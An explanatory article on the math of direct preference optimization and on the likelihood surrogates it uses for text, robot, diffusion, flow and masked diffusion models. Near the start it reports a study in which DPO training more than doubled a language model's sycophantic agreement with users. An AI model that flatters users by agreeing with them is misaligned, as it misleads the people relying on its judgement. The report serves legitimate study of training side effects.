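# The likelihood model inside direct preference optimization and how it shapes what is learned

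## What direct preference optimization assumes about raters and about the model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generative model on comparisons. A rater picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and training makes that output more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO replaces both stages with a single classification loss. On models of up to six billion parameters, it did about as well as RLHF or better. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the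 reinforcement learning algorithm PPO at its best sampling temperature.

In 2026 DPO is an ordinary step in training open models, usually one of several. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses a variant called online DPO, in which a reward model ranks pairs of responses sampled from the model in training. The 70-billion-parameter model of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went through reinforcement learning, then DPO on a fixed dataset, then online DPO. *Jais 2* (2026), an Arabic-centred model family, also uses DPO and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 as earlier users. Beyond chat, *NaturalFlow* (2026) applies DPO to speech translation, and *OffSeeker* (2026) applies it to about 21,000 pairs of research-agent trajectories. *Lens* (2026) describes DPO for diffusion models as a major approach to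 post-training image generators. Microsoft (2026) published a guide to DPO on its Foundry service. According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and existing customers can start jobs only through January 6, 2027.

Comparisons can teach a model behavior that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with its user. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. Predicting what a set of comparisons will teach requires knowing the components of the loss.

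### From comparisons to a loss

Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The rater may be a person, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a strong model does the rating in most of the popular datasets.

In full generality, all there is to know about the raters is a function $\eta(x, y, y')$, the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ on prompt $x$. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from this function. DPO starts from something narrower, the Bradley–Terry model, under which every response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

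$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The model also rules out cycles. If raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. A pool of raters with conflicting tastes can violate this even when each rater is perfectly consistent.

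RLHF looks for the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses) that earns a high reward without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and the constant $\beta$ sets its weight. Without a penalty, the policy could move toward outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring ones.

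This problem has an exact solution. Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, it can go inside the expectation, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - r(x,y)/\beta\big].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy, with a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one:

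$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize, written in terms of $\pi^*$, is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

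Knowing this formula does not make it usable, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. (For images and other continuous outputs it is an integral, as *FestDPO* (2026) writes it, and no easier.) Rafailov and colleagues got around the problem by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

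The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices that contains nothing but policy probabilities. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices yields the DPO loss:

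$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(m)], \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The score $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, and $m$ is the margin. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as entering implicitly, through the reference model. In practice, training compares $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ only on the two responses of each pair and doesn't measure drift anywhere else.

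Writing the reward as a log-ratio does not rule out any reward function, provided that the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under this condition, for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. The proof allows the policy to be any distribution, but a network with a fixed architecture cannot represent every distribution.

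The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A descent step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of $\sigma(-m)$. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) describes, every pair starts with margin 0 and weight 1/2 because the policy equals its reference, and the weight falls as the margin grows. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight. The weighting seems to matter, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it. For anyone implementing the gradient by hand, the correct version is in the main text of their paper. The appendix swaps the two responses inside the sigmoid, which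 would give the most weight to pairs already in the right order. Lambert's line-by-line derivation agrees with the main text.

### Two assumptions in one formula

The DPO loss makes two largely unrelated assumptions. The first, the Bradley–Terry model, specifies how the difference in reward between two outputs affects which one a rater chooses. The second, the policy likelihood $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, specifies how probable each output is, and therefore which outputs become more or less probable together when the parameters change. DPO connects the two by computing the reward from the policy likelihood.

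In the standard code, the loss function receives four numbers for each pair, the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response under the policy and under the reference. It subtracts, multiplies by $\beta$ and applies the log-sigmoid. The words or pixels of a response and the rater's reasons affect the loss only through these numbers. In a language model, each number is a sum of log-probabilities over tokens. In another kind of model, it may come from a Gaussian density or from a rough approximation of a density that nobody can compute, and the model then learns something different from the same formula.

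Researchers have mostly varied how the loss treats raters' choices. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) writes DPO and several related methods, including IPO, SLiC and REBEL, as one general loss with different functions applied to a pair's log-probabilities. All of them leave the policy likelihood unchanged. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* separates the treatment of choices from the policy likelihood by first defining accuracy for any preference predictor. It then examines how closely the predictors available to DPO, which must be differences of policy scores, can approach the best possible predictor.

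It is unclear how seriously to take DPO's assumption that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert reports that the preferred responses for Olmo 3 came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Model size determined the labels, so there was no rater whose choices could be probabilistic. When one response is always preferred, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite gap in reward, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows. Yet in *Olmo 3*, DPO on the full pairs raised performance, while further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered scores on every evaluation. So DPO can be useful even when its assumption about raters is false. The policy likelihood can't be set aside in the same way, because every update passes through its gradient.

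### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives both responses to a prompt a probability of 0.10, and $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization (their default was 0.1). At the start of training, the margin is 0, the implied chance of preferring $y_w$ is 1/2, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

Suppose the reference model gives both responses probability 0.1, and after some training the preferred response has probability 0.08 and the rejected one 0.02. The log-ratio to the reference is $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.223$ for the preferred response and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.609$ for the rejected one, a difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.5$ gives a margin of $\ln 2$. Since $\sigma(\ln 2) = 2/3$, the loss has fallen to $-\ln(2/3) \approx 0.405$.

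By the measure that training reports, this is a clear improvement. The policy has nevertheless become less likely to produce the response that the rater liked. Other outcomes would have earned exactly the same loss:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Left for all other responses | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (start) | 0.10 (start) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
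| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.405 |

The last three rows describe very different models. In one, probability has moved from the pair to responses that no rater compared. In another, the preferred response has become four times as likely. The loss is the same for all three because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their size. Which row a real model ends up in depends on how changing the probability of one response affects the probabilities of others. It is common for the preferred response to become less likely during training that appears successful, an effect called likelihood displacement.

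### DPO as a contrastive objective

The same loss can also be derived from contrastive training of an energy-based model, which explains why it depends so little on absolute probabilities. An energy-based model assigns each output a number, its energy, and makes probability proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$, so lower energy means higher probability. Such models are flexible but awkward to train, because turning energies into probabilities again requires a sum over all possible outputs. Contrastive training avoids the sum by showing the model a real example alongside a decoy and training it to tell them apart.

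DPO fits this description. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat the policy as the reference distribution reweighted by an energy, with the implicit reward as the negative energy. The DPO loss is then noise-contrastive estimation, in its ranking form, with two candidates. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, reach the same point from ordinary maximum likelihood. The negative log-likelihood of a preferred response $y_0$ contains the logarithm of a normalizing constant. They estimate that constant from $y_0$ itself together with $M$ samples from some proposal distribution. The result is

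$$-\hat r_\theta(x,y_0) + \log\sum_{i=0}^{M} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)},$$

and for $M=1$ this is the DPO loss, with the rejected response as the single sample.

On this reading, the rejected response stands in for every other response the model might have produced. A single sample gives a poor estimate of such a large sum, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of sample matters. They pick rejected responses that have a high implicit reward under the current policy, and their algorithm outperformed earlier methods on standard alignment benchmarks. However, the derivation assumes that the preferred response is drawn from the optimal policy and the rejected one from the proposal distribution. Pairs made from a large and a small Qwen model meet neither condition, so for data like Olmo 3's, the contrastive view is better taken as a description of the formula than as a guarantee about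 what it estimates.

### Reading a likelihood as a distance

Metric learning, an older field, is also based on contrasting a good example with a bad one. It trains an encoder to represent items as vectors, called embeddings, so that the distances between them match given judgements of similarity. A typical judgement involves three items: an anchor, an item that belongs with it, and an item that does not.

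The best-known objective is the triplet loss. *FaceNet* (2015) used it for face recognition, with a photograph of some person as the anchor $a$, another photograph of the same person as the positive $p$ and a photograph of somebody else as the negative $n$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \sum \max\big(0,\; d(a,p)^2 - d(a,n)^2 + \alpha\big).$$

Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance between embeddings and $\alpha$ is the target margin. *Deep Metric Learning for Computer Vision* (2023) describes $\alpha$ as the minimum separation between the two distances, and gives a variant that uses cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance. Once a triplet meets its margin, its loss is zero and it stops contributing to training, which is why FaceNet had to search for hard triplets. DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026)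 shows that DPO is a smoothed version of this kind of margin loss, in which the reference policy's log-probability gap between the two responses serves as $\alpha$.

A probabilistic relative of the triplet loss is closer still. Stochastic triplet embedding, in the form that *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) gives, sets the chance that a rater finds $a$ more like $p$ than like $n$ to

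$$\frac{e^{-d(a,p)^2}}{e^{-d(a,p)^2} + e^{-d(a,n)^2}} = \sigma\big(d(a,n)^2 - d(a,p)^2\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with negative squared distance as the reward. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) asks people whether $a$ is "more similar to b or to c". Its formula looks different but can be rearranged into a Bradley–Terry model with reward $-\ln(d^2 + \mu)$, where $d$ is distance and $\mu$ is a small constant. This reward falls slowly at long range, so one very distant item does not dominate. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-d^2/2h^2}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as distance grows, at a rate set by its bandwidth $h$.

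DPO enters this family whenever the log-likelihood of an output is a negative distance plus a constant. For three common distributions it is. Let $\mu$ be the centre of the distribution that the model predicts for a prompt:

| Likelihood | Log-likelihood of $y$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with variance $s^2$ | $-\lVert y-\mu\rVert^2/(2s^2)$ + constant | squared Euclidean |
| Laplace with scale $b$ | $-\lVert y-\mu\rVert_1/b$ + constant | L1, the sum of absolute differences |
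| von Mises–Fisher (on unit vectors) with concentration $\kappa$ | $\kappa\,\mu^\top y$ + constant | cosine, $1-\mu^\top y$ |

The constants depend on the spread of the distribution and not on $y$, so they cancel in the margin, as $Z(x)$ did, as long as the spread is the same for both responses to a prompt. The DPO loss then rewards the model for placing its prediction $\mu$, the anchor, closer to the preferred output than to the rejected one, by more than the reference model did. The identity also works in the other direction. *D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) defines a likelihood from a distance, for an image sampler that has no usable density.

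A model can learn different things from the same kind of comparison, depending on which likelihood it uses. Suppose that outputs are single numbers, the preferred output is 1, the rejected output is 0, and the scale parameters are $s = b = 1$. Under the Gaussian, the preferred output's advantage in log-likelihood is $\mu - \tfrac12$, where $\mu$ is the model's prediction. This advantage grows without limit as $\mu$ increases, so a model that predicts 10 gets a lower loss than one that predicts 1, even though 10 is far from the output the rater chose. Under the Laplace distribution, the advantage is $|\mu| - |\mu - 1|$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at $\mu = 1$ and stays there, so raising the prediction further does not reduce the loss. On the unit sphere, if the preferred output points east and the rejected one points north, the von Mises–Fisher likelihood favours a prediction pointing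 south-east, 45 degrees past the preferred output.

Two differences between DPO and metric learning limit how much of metric learning's theory applies to DPO. First, FaceNet's network produces all three embeddings and training moves all of them, whereas in DPO the two responses are fixed data and training moves only the anchor. Second, raters in metric learning judge which item is more *similar* to the anchor, while preference raters judge which output is *better*. Good outputs need not be close together, and two excellent images for one prompt may have almost no pixels in common. The assumption that better outputs are nearer to the anchor comes from DPO's likelihood model, not from the raters' judgements.

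For text the correspondence is looser again. A language model scores each next token by an inner product between a vector for the context and a vector for the token, and Dai and Du use the identity

$$\phi^\top\nu = \tfrac12\lVert\phi\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert\nu\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert\phi-\nu\rVert^2$$

to turn inner products of that kind into squared distances and Gaussian kernels. But the two extra terms depend on the lengths of the vectors, which vary from token to token. The model also normalizes its scores afresh at every position, given the tokens so far. Once two responses diverge, those normalizing constants differ and no longer cancel in the margin. The negative log-probability of a whole response is still a perfectly good energy, but there is no single fixed point in a space of texts from which it measures the distance.

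## Finding out which likelihood a given model supplies

The DPO loss needs the log-probability of each output, but many generative models cannot compute it. Developers then substitute another number, usually a prediction error with the sign reversed, and leave the rest of the training code unchanged. To judge such a run, we need to know what the code returns in place of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, whether that number is exact, and what can raise it besides the quality that raters were judging.

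### Language models add up token log-probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and assigns each token a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x, y_{<i}).$$

This number is exact, and a single pass through the network yields every term. But a longer response has more terms.

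Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.05 relative to the reference policy, both in a response of 20 tokens and in one of 200. The log-ratios of the two responses are then 1 and 10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ their implicit rewards are 0.1 and 1. If the rater preferred the long response, the margin is 0.9 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.341, even though the per-token gain was the same for both responses. If the rater preferred the short one, the margin is −0.9 and the loss has risen to 1.241. Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens gives 0.05 for both responses, so the margin is zero in either case.

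Models trained with DPO tend to become wordy. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two common datasets in which preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The averages were 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

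Their remedy subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the policy maximizes. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin. A pair with a longer preferred response therefore starts with a positive margin and gets a smaller weight in training. Penalized models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

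These results don't show that summing is to blame, because the data also favoured length a little. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that summing is to blame in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ and find that each derivative is inversely proportional to its own probability. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the loss is much steeper in the probability of the longer response. The calculation is correct, but training adjusts the model's parameters. By the chain rule, the small probability in the denominator cancels, and the gradients of the two log-probabilities enter the update with equal weight. Length matters instead because each of those gradients contains one term per token.

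Liu and colleagues propose a fix that makes sense on either account. It multiplies the log-probability of every token beyond the shorter response's length by a factor between 0 and 1. Across three model families, responses were 10–40% shorter than with DPO, and benchmark scores were higher.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) provides a cleaner test of summing. Its method drops the reference policy, scores a response by $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token, and adds a target margin. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, SimPO achieved a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the average with a sum and changing nothing else cut this to 11.9% and led the model to write long, repetitive text.

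DPO also uses sums, yet it scored 15.1% in the same setting. The reference policy probably explains why DPO does better than SimPO with a sum. A long response has a low total log-probability under both the policy and the reference, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the effect of length. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability after training was 0.82 for SimPO with a sum, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO itself. The DPO models still wrote answers about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so this correlation does not predict how long a model's answers will be.

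Averaging has its own drawbacks. The average is not the log-probability of anything the model can output, so the derivation of the DPO loss from RLHF no longer applies. Averaging also reduces the effect of each token in a long answer. One wrong figure can ruin an answer of 20 or 200 tokens, but it changes the average score of the longer answer only a tenth as much.

### Gaussian action policies measure squared error

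Policies that control robots output continuous actions, such as the movement of an arm, and raters compare short segments of behavior. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, give a segment of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ the score

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

and apply the usual log-sigmoid loss to the difference between two segments. Here $\alpha$ plays the part of $\beta$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later actions count for less.

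The score rests on Hejna and colleagues' assumption that raters judge segments by how close each action is to optimal, rather than by total reward. They assume this because total reward can miss differences that matter to raters. For example, if a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, two segments that end before the goal have equal total rewards, even if the robot moved toward the goal in one and away from it in the other. A rater would surely prefer the first. In reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, an action's closeness to optimal (the optimal advantage) equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that uses the log-ratio to a reference policy instead, which restores the form of DPO's implicit reward.

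In a common design, the network outputs the mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ of a Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$. Substituting the Gaussian density gives

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\,\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) = -\frac{\alpha}{2\tau^2}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\lVert a_t-\mu_\theta(s_t)\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The likelihood is exact, and the constant cancels in the margin if both segments have the same number of steps. As in the earlier single-number example, squared error does not limit how far predictions can move away from the rejected actions.

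A trainable variance adds another shortcut. The margin is proportional to $1/\tau^2$, so the policy can lower the loss on pairs it already ranks correctly by narrowing its Gaussian, without changing its predictions. A falling loss may then mean only that the policy's samples have become less varied.

The method still works in practice. On simulated manipulation tasks, it matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast. But Hejna and colleagues point out that, with finite data, policies that heavily weight actions absent from the dataset can reach the same minimum loss.

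### Diffusion models substitute a denoising error

An image diffusion model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and removes it in $T$ steps to produce an image $x_0$. At each step it draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose mean the network computes from $x_t$. The probability of a complete path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The probability of the final image is an intractable integral over every path that could have led to it.

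Wallace and colleagues got around the problem in 2024 with Diffusion-DPO. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, restate the derivation. It begins by replacing the KL penalty on final images with a penalty on whole paths, which is at least as large. The log-ratio in the margin then becomes a sum over steps, averaged over the paths that could have produced the image:

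$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0)} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}.$$

Computing all $T$ steps for every pair would be slow, but the sum equals $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, moving this average outside the function cannot lower the loss, by Jensen's inequality. Training can therefore use one random step at a time and still minimize an upper bound on the loss.

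The paths should also come from the model's own denoising process, conditioned on ending at the given image, but nobody knows how to sample them efficiently. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the noising process from ordinary diffusion training. This process mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\epsilon$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the noise level. With this substitution, the loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

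The Gaussian assumption enters last. Both models use the same fixed variance $s_t^2$ at step $t$, so the normalizing constants cancel:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} = \frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\rVert^2-\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}.$$

In most diffusion models the network does not output the mean directly. It outputs a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ at the noise in $x_t$, and the mean is a linear function of $x_t$ and this guess. Averaging over $x_{t-1}$ and collecting the constants into a weight $\omega_t$ gives the quantity that Diffusion-DPO uses for each image:

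$$\Delta_\theta(x_0) = \omega_t\big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta T\,[\Delta_\theta(x_0^w)-\Delta_\theta(x_0^l)]\big).$$

The log-likelihood ratio therefore now measures how much better the model removes noise from this image than the reference does. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) describes two further common simplifications. Training estimates the ratio from one noise level and one draw of noise per image, and developers often set $\omega_t$ to a constant instead of the value given by the bound.

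As with text, the loss depends only on the difference between the model's errors on the two images, compared with the same difference for the reference. If the reference has an error of 1.0 on both images, a model with errors of 0.9 on the preferred image and 1.1 on the rejected one gets the same loss as a model with errors of 1.2 and 1.4, even though the second model denoises both images worse than the reference does.

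Li and colleagues identify another side effect. They show that, with many samples from the reference policy, the path-level objective minimizes a forward KL divergence, which is averaged over the ideal policy's outputs. This divergence penalizes a model heavily for missing outputs the ideal policy would produce, but only lightly for producing extra ones. A network that cannot match the ideal policy exactly therefore tends to spread its outputs across everything raters like, which the paper links to blurry or diluted images.

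### Flow models use a velocity error

Flow models are closely related to diffusion models. In the version *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes, a straight line $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ joins each image to a sample of noise, and the network predicts the velocity along it, $\epsilon - x_0$. The model's likelihood can be computed, but this requires solving a differential equation for every image, which takes too much computation to do throughout training. Flow-DPO therefore follows Diffusion-DPO, replacing the noise error with the squared velocity error.

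On the straight-line path, $\epsilon - x_0 = (\epsilon - x_t)/(1-t)$, so the error in the predicted velocity is the error in the predicted noise divided by $1-t$. The squared velocity error is therefore 4 times the squared noise error at $t = 0.5$ and 100 times at $t = 0.9$. Unless the weights compensate, preference comparisons will affect a flow model mostly through its behavior on very noisy inputs.

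Han and colleagues also examine a simplified Flow-DPO loss that subtracts the error on rejected images from the error on preferred ones. This loss can fall without limit because a model's predictions of rejected images can always get worse. They propose a loss that adds two non-negative errors. With pairs generated by the reference model, training on this loss gave a score of 0.87 on a test of rendering text in images, compared with 0.74 for Flow-DPO. Results were mixed with pairs from other sources.

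### A test of the diffusion surrogate

On real images, nobody can check how closely the Diffusion-DPO loss follows the true DPO loss. *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Kawata, Oko and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem small enough that both losses can be estimated. The reference model generates points in the plane from a mixture of two Gaussians, centred at (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 0). Of any two points, the one nearer to (2.5, 0) is preferred.

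Both losses start at 0.346, which is half of $\ln 2$ because the average runs over ordered pairs and only half of them have the preferred point first. After 50 iterations of Diffusion-DPO without regularization, the surrogate had fallen by 10%, to 0.311, but the true loss had fallen by less than 2%, to 0.340. The average distance of generated points from the target fell from 3.26 to 3.01. A regularized run of 200 iterations did worse, lowering the surrogate only to 0.337 and the true loss only to 0.343, while the average distance rose slightly, to 3.30. A method that Kawata and colleagues designed to minimize the true loss directly reached a true loss of 0.328 and an average distance of 2.02.

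In both runs, the surrogate fell below the true loss, which an upper bound cannot do. Kawata and colleagues attribute this to using the noising process in place of the model's own denoising paths, and suspect that the bound "may be too loose" to stand in for the true loss. The results suggest that the surrogate is not just loose but no longer an upper bound.

The test is a toy problem designed by people promoting a competing method. They had to estimate the true loss from a limited number of sampled paths, which they admit introduced some numerical instability. The test doesn't show that Diffusion-DPO fails on images, but it is a good reason to check samples from the model, rather than rely on a falling surrogate loss, when judging whether the policy has moved toward what raters prefer.

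### Masked diffusion language models estimate a bound by sampling

Some language models also generate by diffusion. In training, a masked diffusion model sees a response with a random share $t$ of its tokens hidden and learns to fill them in. To generate, it starts with every token hidden and reveals them over several steps. It has no fixed order of tokens, so it cannot add up log-probabilities from left to right. What it offers is a lower bound:

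$$B_\pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\big[\ell_\pi(y_t,t,y\mid x)\big] \;\le\; \log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $y_t$ is the response with tokens hidden and $\ell_\pi$ measures how well the model recovers them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put this bound in place of each log-probability in the DPO loss and trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, on 350,000 pairs. Since the bound approximates the log-probability of a whole response, length should matter here as it does for ordinary language models.

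The bound is an average over all masking levels and all ways of hiding tokens, so training estimates it from a few random draws. Each pair requires four estimates, for two responses under two models, and each estimate adds noise to the margin. The noise averages to zero in the margin but not in the loss, because the log-sigmoid is curved. Suppose a pair's true margin is 2, and the estimate is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The true loss is 0.127, but the average of the estimated losses is 0.356. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ that sets the size of the update averages 0.26 when it should be 0.12, so noise makes training put too much weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

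Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated margin, and that the variance added per pair is at most four times the average variance of that margin. They reduce this variance in three ways. They draw more samples, they spend each sample on a new masking level instead of drawing several masks at one level, and they use the same masks for the policy and the reference. The last of these costs nothing. The two models are similar, so on the same masks their errors are similar too and largely cancel. An ablation shows what each choice is worth:

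| Masking levels × masks per level | Same masks for policy and reference | Variance of margin | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

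With one sample, the standard deviation of the margin is about 6.6, enough to swing the weight of a pair from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Drawing more samples, each at its own masking level, raised the score on every benchmark shown, but drawing four masks at a single level lowered the HumanEval score. The last row is harder to explain. Separate masks made the variance about a thousand times larger, and the HumanEval score fell below the 49.4 that LLaDA had before preference training, but performance in mathematics barely dropped and the chat score was the highest of any row. Low variance is worth having, particularly when it takes no extra computation, but it doesn't reliably predict benchmark scores.

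Drawing more samples does not reduce the gap between the bound and the true log-probability. Zhu and colleagues consider this gap negligible, citing earlier work on well-trained models. That may hold at the start of preference training, but the DPO loss pushes down the bound for rejected responses, and a lower bound can fall without any change in the true log-probability. The difference between two lower bounds is also not a bound on the difference between the true log-probabilities. How much this matters for models of LLaDA's size is an open question.

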